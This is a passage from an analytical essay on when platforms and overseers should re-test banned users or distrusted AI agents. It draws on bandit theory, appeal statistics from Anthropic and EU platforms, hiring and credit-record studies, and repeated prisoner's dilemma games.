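So far *B* has included everyone's gains. Suppose only 20 of the 100 units are the platform's fees and the other 80 are the seller's income. A platform that counts only its own share compares 3.6 with 13 at *q* = 0.2 and refuses the test. It won't test any account with *q* below about 48%. Accounts with *q* between 15% and 48% stay excluded even though testing them would do more good than harm overall.

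The platform may also ignore harm to its customers. If it bears only a tenth of *h* and *L*, and still counts only its own 20 units of benefit, the break-even point drops back to about 13%. The two omissions nearly cancel here by coincidence. A designer should first write down the full amounts, then decide openly whether to give some people's losses less weight.

When the platform can't afford every worthwhile test, it can rank the cases by expected net gain. Take three banned accounts that differ only in *q* and *B*:

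| Account | Chance it is safe | Value of restoring it | Net gain from a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time trader | 10% | 300 | 12.5 |
| Occasional seller | 20% | 100 | 5 |
| Nearly dormant account | 30% | 20 | −6.1 |

The account most likely to be safe comes last in the queue because restoring it achieves little, although sorting only by the classifier's score would put it first.

This calculation leaves out what a test can reveal about other cases. If the bicycle seller passes, for example, the platform may find that its classifier misreads a phrase many honest sellers use. So a test can be worth running even if it doesn't meet the rule when judged on one account alone. Bandit theory includes this kind of value over a long series of decisions.

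### How often to return to an option that looks worse

Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, proved a lower limit on how often inferior options must be tested. The limit applies to any chooser whose total loss, compared with always picking the best option, grows more slowly than any power of the number of decisions *n*. Over a long run, such a chooser must on average try each inferior option at least about (log *n*)/*I* times, where *I* is the average amount of evidence one trial gives that the option is worse than the best one.

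The logarithm comes from limiting the chance of dropping the best option. That mistake causes a loss on nearly all of the *n* decisions, so its chance has to be roughly as small as 1/*n*. The chance that *m* trials make a good option look this bad shrinks like e^(−*mI*). Setting that equal to 1/*n* gives *m* = (log *n*)/*I*.

For options that either succeed or fail, *I* is *s* log(*s*/*t*) + (1 − *s*) log((1 − *s*)/(1 − *t*)), where *s* is the inferior option's success rate and *t* is the best option's. If the best agent succeeds on 60% of tasks, the formula gives these figures:

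| Tasks assigned so far | Trials of an agent with a 50% success rate | Trials of an agent with a 30% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 338 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 451 | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 677 | 75 |

The formula is accurate only for large *n*, so the first row is rough. The tests never stop, but they become rare. The 50% agent's share of the work falls from about a third to less than 0.1%. It needs far more trials than the 30% agent because its results are harder to tell apart from the best agent's.

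The minimum applies only under two conditions. The first is that the chooser counts all future losses equally, since a learner that discounts the future can do best by stopping its re-tests. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) states the second precisely: the chooser must keep its losses low for every combination of options that the designer considers possible. If the designer already knows that agents of a certain kind can't reach 60%, the system doesn't need to keep checking them.

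A chooser can also test much less, usually without much loss. *Asymptotic Behavior of Minimal-Exploration Allocation Policies* (2015) studies a policy that tries any option with fewer than *g*(*t*) trials by time *t* and otherwise follows the greedy rule. However slowly the designer makes *g* grow, the loss in almost every run eventually grows just as slowly. Lai and Robbins's minimum applies to the average over all runs, including rare ones where a good option looks bad for a very long time. In decisions about bans, those rare runs are the cases where someone is wrongly excluded.

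### Fixed schedules for re-testing

Lai and Siegmund (2018) describe Robbins's schedule of forced experiments in *Herbert Robbins*. The chooser picks the option that looks best so far, except at a sparse set of preset times, when it must try the option with fewer trials. Lai and Robbins preferred rules that adjust to the data, because the best schedule depends on the success rates the chooser is trying to learn.

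A fixed schedule is still easier to audit. Qi, Guo and Zhu (2023), in *Forced Exploration in Bandit Problems*, let the designer set the longest gap between trials. The software follows the greedy rule until some option has gone untried for that long, and then it tries that option once. After every option has had a turn, the permitted gap can get longer. Their formulas give roughly this many forced tests of an unpopular option in 10,000 decisions:

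| Longest gap between tests | Forced tests |
|---|---|
| Always 100 decisions | 100 |
| One decision longer each round | 140 |
| Twice as long each round | 13 |

Thirteen tests may be too few to rescue a good agent after a bad start. Qi and colleagues prove that losses grow only logarithmically with time if the gaps between tests lengthen slowly enough, given the difference between the options. For success rates of 60% and 50%, the gaps can lengthen by only about 0.5% per round under their condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, but a designer who wants to rely on this guarantee has to lengthen the gaps very slowly when the options are close.

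The designer usually doesn't know the difference in advance. *Deterministic Sequencing of Exploration and Exploitation for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2011) handles this by letting the number of tests grow as the logarithm times any slowly increasing factor. The loss then grows at the same rate. The slower the factor grows, the larger the fixed loss, so a schedule whose loss grows slowly in the long run can still do badly over the life of a real system.

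### Options that change

These schedules space tests further and further apart on the assumption that the options stay the same. With gaps that double, the software tests an option at around decision 8,200 and then not again until about 16,400. If a developer replaces a faulty agent just after the first of these tests, the software will not test the new version for more than 8,000 decisions.

Qi and colleagues deal with this by restarting the schedule at regular intervals and comparing the options using only recent outcomes. If the doubling schedule restarts every 1,000 decisions, an excluded option gets eight or nine forced tests in each interval. That is more than 80 in 10,000 decisions, compared with 13 without restarts, and the number of tests grows in proportion to time. Shortening the intervals reduces how long the overseer relies on old results after an option changes, but wastes more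 tests on options that haven't changed.

When to re-test a banned account depends more on calendar time than on the number of decisions. In the restricted-posting example, a failed test left a 2.6% chance that the account was safe. Suppose 2% of unsafe accounts become safe each month, perhaps because their owners recover them from hijackers. The chance then takes about seven months to climb back to the break-even point of 15%. If only 0.5% become safe each month, it takes more than two years. The best interval between tests is somewhat longer than the time to break-even, because a test at that point gains nothing on average.

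A specific event can justify a test before the scheduled date. If a company barred an agent for leaking records and then learns that the developer has replaced the model, *q* rises sharply, and the company has no reason to wait. The overseer can't rely on such news alone, because developers and account owners won't always report changes.

### A last chance before the overseer discards an option

Keeping an excluded option available can be expensive. A company may have to maintain an idle agent's software connections, or store a banned user's data so that staff can restore the account. *Keeping Your Options Open* (Forand, 2015) models a decision maker who pays to maintain every idle project and cannot recover one after discarding it. Each project is either good or bad, and the search ends with the first success.

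Without upkeep, the best plan is always to work on the project most likely to be good. With upkeep, it can be better to start by giving the less promising project one last chance and discarding it if it fails, because this lets the decision maker end its upkeep without giving it up untried.

In Forand's three-period example, a good project succeeds in 40% of trials and a bad one never does. Each trial costs 0.06, an idle project costs 0.015 per period, and a success is worth 1. Project A has a 45% chance of being good. Suppose project B has a 32% chance. The payoff formulas then give:

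| Plan | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Discard B now and try A three times | 0.201 |
| Try A twice while keeping B, then try B | 0.200 |
| Try B once, discard it if it fails, then try A twice | 0.209 |

At 25%, it is best to discard B immediately rather than give it a last chance. The switch comes at about 30%. Forand reports that keeping B in reserve is best over a narrow range in this example, but the formulas as written don't produce such a range.

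In the full model, giving the weaker project a last chance is sometimes best if upkeep is below a certain level. Above that level, the decision maker should always discard the weaker project immediately. The last chance gets shorter as upkeep rises or the stronger project looks more promising.

The model fits choosing between agents better than deciding on bans, because one good agent may be enough for a job, while restoring one safe user does nothing for another. A failed project in the model also harms no outsiders. The practical lesson is to re-test before any step that makes exclusion permanent, such as deleting the account's history. A single test may still be a poor safeguard, because a good project B fails its only trial 60% of the time.

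### Uncertainty, scores and random choice

An overseer with many excluded options can choose which to re-test at random or by score. Stripe used scores when it released more payments near the threshold. A designer can combine the two methods by re-testing a small random sample for measurement and choosing the rest with the cost-benefit rule. Neither method accounts for how much evidence a low score is based on.

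An *upper confidence bound* does this by adding a bonus for uncertainty to each option's estimated value. In the method that Lai and Robbins introduced, the overseer re-tests an option when the most optimistic plausible estimate of its value is at least as high as the leader's ordinary estimate. For normally distributed outcomes with standard deviation σ, the optimistic estimate is roughly

average + σ × √(2 log *n* / *m*)

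where *n* is the number of decisions so far and *m* is the number of trials of that option. The bonus shrinks with each trial and grows slowly while the option sits idle.

Suppose the leading agent succeeds on 60% of tasks. Agent C has one success in four tasks, and agent D has ten in forty, so both average 25%. After 1,000 decisions, with σ = 0.5, C's bonus is 0.93 and D's is 0.29. C's optimistic estimate is above 100%, so C gets another task. D's is 54%, still below the leader's 60%, so if nothing else changes, D has to wait until about 18,000 decisions have passed.

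Thompson sampling also favours C, but it chooses partly at random instead of by a fixed comparison. If every success rate was equally likely at the start, C's record leaves about a 9% chance that its success rate is above 60%, while D's leaves about 4 in a million. In a choice between the leader and one of these agents, Thompson sampling would give C roughly one task in eleven and D almost none.

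The rate of re-testing depends on the random distribution used. *Thompson sampling* (2026) shows that the standard version for normally distributed outcomes typically returns to inferior options at the Lai–Robbins rate, but that other versions can return arbitrarily slowly. A designer therefore still has to check how often an overseer re-tests, even if it uses Thompson sampling.

Both methods favour options with little history, so a swindler can exploit them by opening a new account. If the platform can't link the new account to the old one, each new account gets the full bonus.

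### Apple tasting

In *apple tasting*, a version of one-sided feedback, the learner accepts or rejects cases one at a time. The name refers to a taster who finds out whether an apple is good only by biting into it. Helmbold and colleagues studied this model in 2000, and their method randomly turns some of a learner's rejections into acceptances, with a probability that falls over time.

*Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (Bechavod and Roth, 2022) explains how one-sided feedback differs from an ordinary bandit problem. A bandit player always sees the payoff of the chosen option. An apple taster who accepts an apple learns whether it was good, and therefore whether rejecting it would have been right. A taster who rejects an apple learns nothing about it, but still bears the loss if it was good.

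Random acceptances did worse than a greedy filter in the spam study mentioned earlier. Jiang and colleagues instead accept a case when its predicted value plus an uncertainty bonus exceeds the cutoff. The bonus is large for a case unlike those the learner has already accepted, and it shrinks as similar cases come in.

They tested this on ten public datasets, including bank marketing, credit risk and reoffending. Each learner started with 5% of the data, and the remaining cases arrived in sequence. For each wrong decision, the loss was the distance between the case's estimated true value and the cutoff, so rejecting a clearly good case cost more than rejecting a borderline one. Some of the results, with lower numbers being better, were:

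| Dataset and model | Greedy | Random extra acceptances | Same bonus for every case | Uncertainty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing, linear | 164.23 | 117.86 | 86.26 | 74.64 |
| Adult income, linear | 239.45 | 211.74 | 162.31 | 144.92 |
| Eye state from brain signals, linear | 256.47 | 175.80 | 96.85 | 119.70 |
| Bank marketing, logistic | 23.22 | 23.18 | 23.20 | 23.23 |

In these rows, half of the cases were below the cutoff. Across the main results at this cutoff and a stricter one, the uncertainty bonus had the lowest loss in 18 of 20 comparisons with linear models and 15 of 20 with logistic models. On the bank marketing data, it cut the greedy learner's loss by more than half with a linear model but made no difference with a logistic one. A fixed bonus often did nearly as well, so a designer may get much of the benefit just by being more lenient early.

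The experiment somewhat favoured the exploring methods, because Jiang and colleagues tuned each one's level of exploration to do well on the data. An overseer in live use couldn't do that in advance. They also took the "true" values from a model fitted to the complete dataset, so the losses don't directly measure real outcomes.

Their theory also counts against doing all the exploration at the start. A learner that accepts everyone for a while and then stops updating needs on the order of 1/ε³ cases to reduce its average loss to ε. The adaptive learner needs about 1/ε², ignoring smaller factors, which is roughly a tenth as many when ε = 0.1.

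### Limiting the mistakes in each round

Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, object to methods that begin by accepting everyone, because an organisation may not survive a bad first year, however useful the data. In every round, their own method limits the expected share of accepted cases that turn out bad.

The method divides cases into two regions. In the "exploit" region, the learner has seen enough outcomes to rely on a classifier. In the "explore" region it has not, so it accepts a sample of cases. The classifier has a stricter limit on mistakes than the method as a whole, which leaves room for mistakes in the sample. As outcomes come in, cases move from the explore region to the exploit region.

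Suppose a lender allows up to 10% of its loans to default. Its classifier approves 1,000 familiar applicants, of whom 5% default. If the lender expects half of the unfamiliar applicants to default, it can approve 125 of them, because 50 + 62.5 defaults are 10% of 1,125 loans. Even if every unfamiliar applicant defaulted, it could approve 55 and stay within the limit. A designer can therefore set a safe number of tests without knowing what share of unfamiliar applicants would default.

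Keswani and colleagues prove that their method eventually explores every group and approaches the best classifier that respects the limit. In tests on income and credit data, it accepted more of the good cases in every group but performed slightly worse overall. For the proof, they assume that the organisation's existing rule already meets the limit. The limit also covers only the number of mistakes, so it gives little protection if one unsafe case can do far more harm than the rest.

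### Exploration in hiring

In *Hiring as Exploration* (2025), Li, Raymond and Bergman applied an upper confidence bound to 88,666 applications for professional jobs at a large American company. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants after reading their résumés, and only a tenth of interviews led to a hire.

Li and colleagues trained a model on applications from 2016 and 2017 to predict whom the company would hire after an interview. They ran two versions on applications from January 2018 to April 2019, updating both after every 100 applicants. One picked the applicants with the highest predictions. The other first added to each prediction 1.96 times a measure of how unusual the applicant was compared with the training data.

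| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Model without a bonus | 4.2% | 32% |
| Model with an uncertainty bonus | 24.3% | 27% |

About 13% of all applicants were Black or Hispanic. The ordinary model chose a smaller share from these groups, even though it kept learning from its choices. The exploring model chose a larger share without being given a diversity target, and a version without access to race or gender still chose more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did. The exploring model's choices led to about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the ordinary model's, but no fewer than the recruiters'.

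The models' hiring rates are estimates, because the company never interviewed many of the applicants the models chose. Li and colleagues estimated those applicants' outcomes from the outcomes of similar applicants who did get interviews. This works only if recruiters weren't rejecting people for good reasons missing from the data. Li and colleagues could check this because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random. The applicants whom strict recruiters selected did no better than those whom lenient recruiters selected, which makes it less likely that recruiters had such reasons.

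The missing interviews also limited what the models could learn. If the exploring model selected 50 theatre graduates but the company had interviewed only five, the model received five results. Its estimates would then stay uncertain for longer and it would keep choosing theatre graduates, so the amount of exploration might differ in a live trial. Another limitation is that the main outcome was the company's own decision to hire, and job performance data were available for only a few people.

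Sixteen months may be too short for the extra learning to show a benefit. Li and colleagues note that a model without a bonus can do just as well when the starting data are rich and nothing changes. The bonus helps more when data are sparse or the link between a résumé and success shifts. In Li, Raymond and Bergman's 2020 working-paper version, the exploring algorithms also learned more effectively about simulated changes in applicants' hiring potential.

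### Risk to people who did not agree to it

A disappointing interview wastes a few hours of the company's own time, but when a platform re-tests a swindler, his customers may lose their money. They never agreed to the experiment and may not know about it. Lai and Robbins called clinical trials a "more worthy setting" for bandit problems than slot machines, but patients in a trial normally give consent and may benefit from the treatment. On this view, an overseer has no right to risk other people's safety to get information, even if the total benefits exceed the total harm.

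One reply is that a wrongful ban also harms someone who didn't agree to it. The overseer imposed the ban, so keeping it isn't simply leaving things alone. This gives the bicycle seller a claim too, but it doesn't show that customers must bear the risk of settling it, because her gain doesn't compensate the person whom the swindler defrauds.

A stronger reply is to compare re-tests with risks the platform already accepts. If 10% of new accounts are unsafe and each unsafe account costs other people 200, the expected loss is 20 per newcomer, compared with 12 for the restricted test at *q* = 0.2. A platform that admits newcomers freely can't consistently reject this test for exposing customers to risk. The comparison depends on the restrictions, because full readmission at *q* = 0.2 would bring an expected loss of 160.

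The customers who lose money during a test this year may not be the ones who benefit from a more accurate overseer next year, which weakens the argument that exploration helps everyone. The platform can address this by refunding losses during a test, holding payments until goods arrive, or offering the tested seller only to buyers who have agreed to the risk. Refunds also give the platform a reason to limit losses, since it has to cover them. None of these measures helps when the harm is an injury or a leaked secret that money can't put right.

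People who accept these replies may still disagree about how much weight to give harm that people did not consent to. Under the cost-benefit rule, if the designer counts such harm double, the break-even chance of safety in the restricted-posting example rises from 15% to 26%, and the platform no longer tests accounts with a 20% chance of being safe.

Excluded users may object that a lottery gives a second chance to one of them and not to another just like them. An equal lottery meets Bechavod and Roth's definition of fairness, which requires similar people to have similar chances of acceptance but allows their results to differ. In their model, a panel reports pairs of people whose chances seem too far apart, and the designer decides how many panel members must object before the difference counts as unfair. A platform could set up such a panel for its re-tests, but the panel in the model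 compares only the people the system is judging. To address the original objection, the platform would also have to ask the customers who bear the risk.

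## Readmitting banned users and distrusted agents

Banned users and distrusted agents, unlike blocked payments, can respond to being excluded. Users may appeal, open another account, behave well while someone is watching, or give up and leave. An overseer that offers a way back has to consider who will take it and how they will behave afterward.

The main ways back differ in the evidence they produce:

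| Way back | New evidence | Who gets it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | The user's explanation | People who think an appeal is worth the trouble | The reviewer may repeat the first mistake |
| Expiry of the ban | Ordinary behaviour after the user returns | Everyone who waits | Unsafe users return along with safe ones |
| Probation with limited access | Behaviour under restrictions | Users whom the overseer selects | Unsafe users can behave well until it ends |
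| Review by a second overseer | Another judgement of the old evidence | Every case sent for review | Both overseers may make the same mistakes |

Appeals and second reviews put nobody at risk while the case is open, but they mostly go over old evidence. Letting a ban expire or readmitting the user on probation shows how they behave now, though it puts other people at some risk.

### What Anthropic's appeal figures show

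Anthropic bans accounts that break its rules for using Claude. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), its detection and enforcement systems use Claude models as classifiers. Banned users can still log in and fill out an appeal form, and Anthropic tells them its Safeguards team can then investigate.

The company has published totals for four half-years, first in *Platform Security* (2025) and then in editions of *System Trust and Reporting* from August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026:

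| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Share of appeals overturned | Share of bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

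Neither percentage tells us how many bans were wrongful. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received about 3,500 appeals for every 100,000 bans and overturned about 370. Two very different situations, both invented, would produce those totals:

| Per 100,000 bans | Few wrongful bans | Many wrongful bans |
|---|---|---|
| Safe users among those banned | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Safe users who appeal | 411 (41%) | 1,000 (5%) |
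| Unsafe users who appeal | 3,089 (3.1%) | 2,500 (3.1%) |
| Safe users whom the reviewer restores | 370 (90% of their appeals) | 370 (37% of their appeals) |

The share of wrongful bans is 1% in the first case and 20% in the second. To tell which case it is in, Anthropic would need to know how often banned safe users appeal and how often its reviewers recognise that they are safe. Many safe users may not appeal, for example because they had only just opened the account and can easily switch to another chatbot. A scammer who makes money from an account has a stronger reason to appeal.

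If every overturned ban was a mistake, at least 0.37% of bans were wrongful. This minimum is rough, because some appeals concern bans from an earlier half-year and some unsafe users may have won their appeals. A platform may also reverse a ban because its rules have changed. YouTube, for instance, judges appeals by its current policies rather than those in force at the time of the ban.

Between the last two periods, bans rose about eightfold and overturned bans about twenty-fivefold. The classifiers may have made more mistakes, the reviewers may have become better or more lenient, or more of the people who appealed may have been innocent. The grounds for a ban that Anthropic has added to its original list, including breaches of its terms of service and use from unsupported regions, don't explain the jump alone. Anthropic already listed them in the report for late 2025, when it overturned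 only 3.3% of appeals. Withholding a small random share of bans would be a better way to measure wrongful exclusions.

### Appeals on other platforms

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that online platforms in the European Union reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed. That share is much larger than Anthropic's, but the two aren't comparable because the EU total includes deleted posts as well as suspended accounts. For terminated channels, YouTube states in *Second chances on YouTube* (2025) only that it upholds most of the decisions that creators appeal.

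Article 21 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, also lets users take a dispute to a certified body outside the company. According to the Commission, these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. People who go to an outside body are likely to have unusually strong cases or a lot at stake, so this doesn't mean half of all moderation decisions are wrong.

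The outside bodies often have nothing to review when users dispute account bans. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube between April 2025 and March 2026. Courthouse News' *Big Tech's moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe's appeals system* reports that more than 14,000 users asked the centre to review a ban or restriction, and that over 5,000 of these disputes were eligible. The centre received enough evidence to assess fewer than 150 of them. Meta supplied the relevant content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 account cases, according to the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. The centre's chief executive told Courthouse News that platforms often blame "operational limitations".

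When a platform doesn't supply the evidence, the centre issues a default decision in the user's favour. It issued more than 7,000 of these during the year, across all types of dispute. A default decision doesn't establish that the user was safe, so counting these decisions as reversals overstates the number of proven mistakes. The platform can also ignore the centre's rulings, which aren't binding. A designer who wants outside review to correct bans has to keep the evidence behind each ban in a form an outsider can examine.

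### When the second reviewer makes the same mistake

In June 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, ruled for the first time on a permanently disabled account. The case, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), concerned an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board agreed that Meta was right to disable the account but criticised how the company handles bans in general.

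More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission. Many came from users who said Meta had disabled their accounts for child sexual exploitation content they had never posted, and some said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The comments come from people with a grievance and the Board calls them anecdotal, so they don't show how common such mistakes are. But they fit the Board's view that an appeal achieves nothing if the same automated process judges the same inputs again. The Board wants users to be able to explain their side in writing and people to review borderline cases. Because the case was a pilot, the Board offered these as principles and made no formal recommendations to Meta.

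European law already requires some of this. Article 20 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires platforms to run an internal complaints system and have qualified staff supervise its decisions rather than leave them entirely to software. Companies that don't comply risk fines of up to 6% of global revenue, as the law firm RPC notes in *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026).

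A company could instead send appeals to a second AI model, but that model may share the first one's weaknesses. Suppose 100 safe users appeal, and the second model misjudges a tenth of safe accounts. If its mistakes were unrelated to the first model's, it would restore 90 of the users. But suppose the first model banned 60 of them because it misread the phrase "quick payment" in their posts. If the second model misreads the phrase too, it restores none of those 60 and only 36 of the other 40. Staff who see it uphold 64 of the 100 bans may conclude that the first model was mostly right, although all 100 bans were mistakes. A third model with the same weakness would restore only three or four more users.

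A hiring experiment from September 2026 shows how closely models from different companies can agree. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, gave ten open models a job vacancy and two candidate profiles and asked which candidate to interview. They repeated this for 76 occupations, varying the age, race and gender that one profile suggested. They tested each model before and after post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

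Bone and colleagues counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that candidate less than half the time. This happened to 5.6% of candidates before post-training and 17.3% after it. If each model had picked its favourite by tossing a coin, only about 1% of candidates would have been excluded this way. So a candidate who fails with one of these models can't expect an independent judgment from the next.

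Most of the added agreement was unrelated to age, race or gender. When Bone and colleagues removed the effect of those traits, the average correlation between two models' choices still rose by 0.38, while the correlation between the models' demographic biases rose by only 0.09. Post-training also made the models pay more attention to how well a candidate's skills and experience matched the job. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect better judgement, but the experiment has no job performance data to test whether the models were right or shared the same errors. The demographic biases still had an effect, as the models systemically excluded 20.1% of the older candidates and 14.5% of the younger ones.

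These were fairly small models reading short profiles, so the percentages may not apply to a moderation system. A designer can measure the problem directly by giving the second reviewer accounts that the first is known to have banned wrongly and checking what share it restores. If the share is low, the designer can withhold the first verdict and add evidence that the first overseer lacked, such as the user's explanation or a longer history. Bone and colleagues suggest that companies use their own data in post-training instead of common public datasets, which should make models' mistakes less alike.

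### Letting bans and records expire

When bans expire, safe users can return even if they never appeal and nobody recognises the mistake, provided they are still interested. Meta's strikes expire after a year, but its permanent account bans don't.

Article 23 of the Digital Services Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but only after a warning and "for a reasonable period of time". Platforms must judge each case on its own facts, including the gravity of the misuse and, where possible, the user's intention. legalblog.ie's *Online Platforms* adds that they must publish examples of what they consider when setting the length of a suspension. However, the Commission reports that platforms took 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms, not because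 of reports that content was illegal. Article 23 therefore probably does not affect most permanent bans.

Credit records provide better evidence of what happens after expiry. When someone in the United States goes bankrupt, credit bureaus add a flag to that person's record. They remove it after ten years for a Chapter 7 bankruptcy, which cancels most debts, and usually after seven for a Chapter 13 bankruptcy, which involves a repayment plan. They remove it on schedule whether or not the person's finances have improved.

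Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2016), in *Bad Credit, No Problem?*, compared people whose bankruptcy flags were removed from their credit reports after seven years with people who still had theirs. Three years after removal, the first group's credit card limits had risen by $1,510 more than the second group's, from an average of $3,027. Lenders had been using the flag to limit how much credit people got.

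The flag still contained useful information. Dobbie and colleagues compared people whose flags had disappeared within the past year with people who had similar credit scores but had never filed for bankruptcy. About 19% of those who had never filed fell behind on a card in the next three years. The rate for former bankrupts was 6.4 percentage points higher, so about a quarter of them fell behind. The gap was wider for mortgages, at 10.8 points above a base of 11.7%. An overseer that lets its bans expire can likewise expect returning users to be riskier than others, though many will cause no trouble.

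Removing the same flag had no measurable effect on employment or earnings, and knowing about a recently removed flag wouldn't have helped an employer predict whether someone would keep a job. A record's expiry date should therefore depend on the decision it is used for. A platform might still consider an old payment fraud when it sets a seller's payment limits but ignore it when it moderates her comments.

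An earlier study, Musto's *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?* (2004), was more pessimistic. It followed people through the removal of Chapter 7 flags. Those with the best scores gained about $1,800 in card limits on average. Over the next few years, former bankrupts had lower scores and more missed payments than their scores before the removal had predicted. This suggests that the extra credit itself may have got some of them into trouble. Dobbie and colleagues did not find such strong evidence of later harm, and argue that their comparison group makes their study better suited to measuring long-run effects.

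### Who pays when records disappear

Deleting a bad record can also hurt people who never had one. In 2012 a new law in Chile forced credit bureaus to stop reporting the defaults of 2.8 million people, about a fifth of all adults. Banks could no longer distinguish many defaulters from similar people who had always paid. *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* (Liberman, Neilson and colleagues, 2018) found that lenders' predicted costs fell by 29% for the group that benefited and rose by 22% for the group that lost out. The first group borrowed 11.8% more and the second 6.4% less. Because the second group was larger, total borrowing across both fell by 3.5%. Poorer borrowers with clean records who otherwise resembled defaulters lost the most.

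The American rule appears to cost much less. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets* summarises research on car loans, which estimates that removing bankruptcy flags transfers about $19 million a year to people who had gone bankrupt and reduces total economic benefit by about $598,000, or three cents for each dollar transferred. American bureaus remove flags that are at least seven years old, a few at a time, whereas Chile deleted recent defaults for a large part of the population at once. The age of the records and the scale of the deletions probably explain much of the difference, though the two studies also measured different things.

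A platform can avoid the Chilean problem by ending the ban but keeping the record of the fraud. If it erased the record, it couldn't tell returning swindlers from new sellers, and it would have to treat all new sellers with more suspicion. With the record, it can let a former swindler return under closer supervision without supervising honest newcomers more closely too.

### Probation and repeated attempts

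Since October 2025, YouTube has run a pilot that lets some creators request a new channel one year after it terminated their old one. According to *Rejoining the YouTube Community After a Channel Termination*, the pilot excludes creators YouTube removed for copyright infringement or for breaking its rules on creator responsibility. When reviewing other requests, YouTube considers whether the creator's violations were especially severe or persistent, and whether the creator may still harm the community.

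An approved creator starts a new channel with no subscribers but can upload old videos that comply with the rules. Early violations reach few people, so the new channel works as a form of probation, though YouTube doesn't call it that. A successful appeal restores the old channel. The new one is a poor substitute for a creator whom YouTube terminated by mistake, because the old audience is gone. Anyone terminated a second time gets no further chance "at this time", according to PPC Land's *YouTube launches pilot program for terminated creators*.

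Instagram has few penalties between a warning and a permanent ban. In the Oversight Board's case, Meta restricted the account ten times before disabling it, but each restriction only stopped the user from broadcasting live, while his violations were in ordinary posts. The Board doubted that such penalties change behaviour and suggested making an account read-only for a set period.

To produce evidence, probation has to allow the behaviour that led to the ban, on a scale small enough to limit the damage. A read-only account prevents harmful posts, but the platform learns nothing about how its owner would post. The bicycle seller would need to be able to list a few items and message buyers, because the platform would learn almost nothing from a month without incident if she could only browse.

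Every retest that lets a safe user show she is safe also gives unsafe users a chance to pass. In the restricted-posting test described earlier, safe accounts pass 90% of the time and unsafe accounts 5% of the time. An unsafe account with 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of passing at least once, the same as the criminal with the stolen card.

Suppose a platform bans 1,000 accounts, of which 200 are safe, and lets each one try again with a clean slate until it passes:

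| Attempt | Safe accounts readmitted | Unsafe accounts readmitted |
|---|---|---|
| First | 180 | 40 |
| Second | 18 | 38 |
| Third | 2 | 36 |
| Fourth to twentieth | 0 | 399 |

Almost all the benefit comes from the first attempt. On the second, the platform readmits twice as many unsafe accounts as safe ones, and by the twentieth it has readmitted 513 of the 800 unsafe accounts.

The platform can prevent this by carrying the evidence over from one test to the next. A pass on the first attempt raises the chance that an account is safe from 20% to 82%. A pass after one failure raises it to only 32%, and a pass after two failures to about 5%. A platform that ignores earlier failures will put the chance at 82% after any pass.

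The 64% figure is correct only if the attempts are independent. If the same 5% of unsafe users pass every time and the rest always fail, allowing 20 attempts readmits no more unsafe users than allowing one. But if people learn from each failure what the test checks, their chances improve and the share who eventually pass could exceed 64%. The designer should therefore measure pass rates by attempt number instead of assuming one fixed rate.

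Carrying evidence over can also harm safe users if the platform counts it twice, for example by treating two failures over the same misread phrase as separate strikes. The platform has to know that two accounts belong to the same person, and it may wrongly link a new user to someone who shares her computer. Users should be able to challenge such a link as well as the ban.

### Forgiveness between agents

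When one agent lets another down, it may be unclear whether the failure was deliberate. Game theorists study this problem with the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses the standard payoffs, in which two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. When the players meet repeatedly, each can reward or punish the other's earlier choices.

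Suppose both players want to cooperate, but each defects by accident in 1% of rounds. If they retaliate permanently after any defection, cooperation lasts only until the first accident. The chance that neither player defects by accident in 100 rounds is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. A permanent ban for a single failure has the same weakness. Almost every agent, even a very reliable one, will fail once and be excluded if it works for long enough.

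*Tit-for-tat* is less severe. The player cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. When both players use it, an accidental defection still sets off a long series of retaliations, because each punishes the other's previous punishment. *Generous tit-for-tat* breaks the series by sometimes cooperating after a defection.

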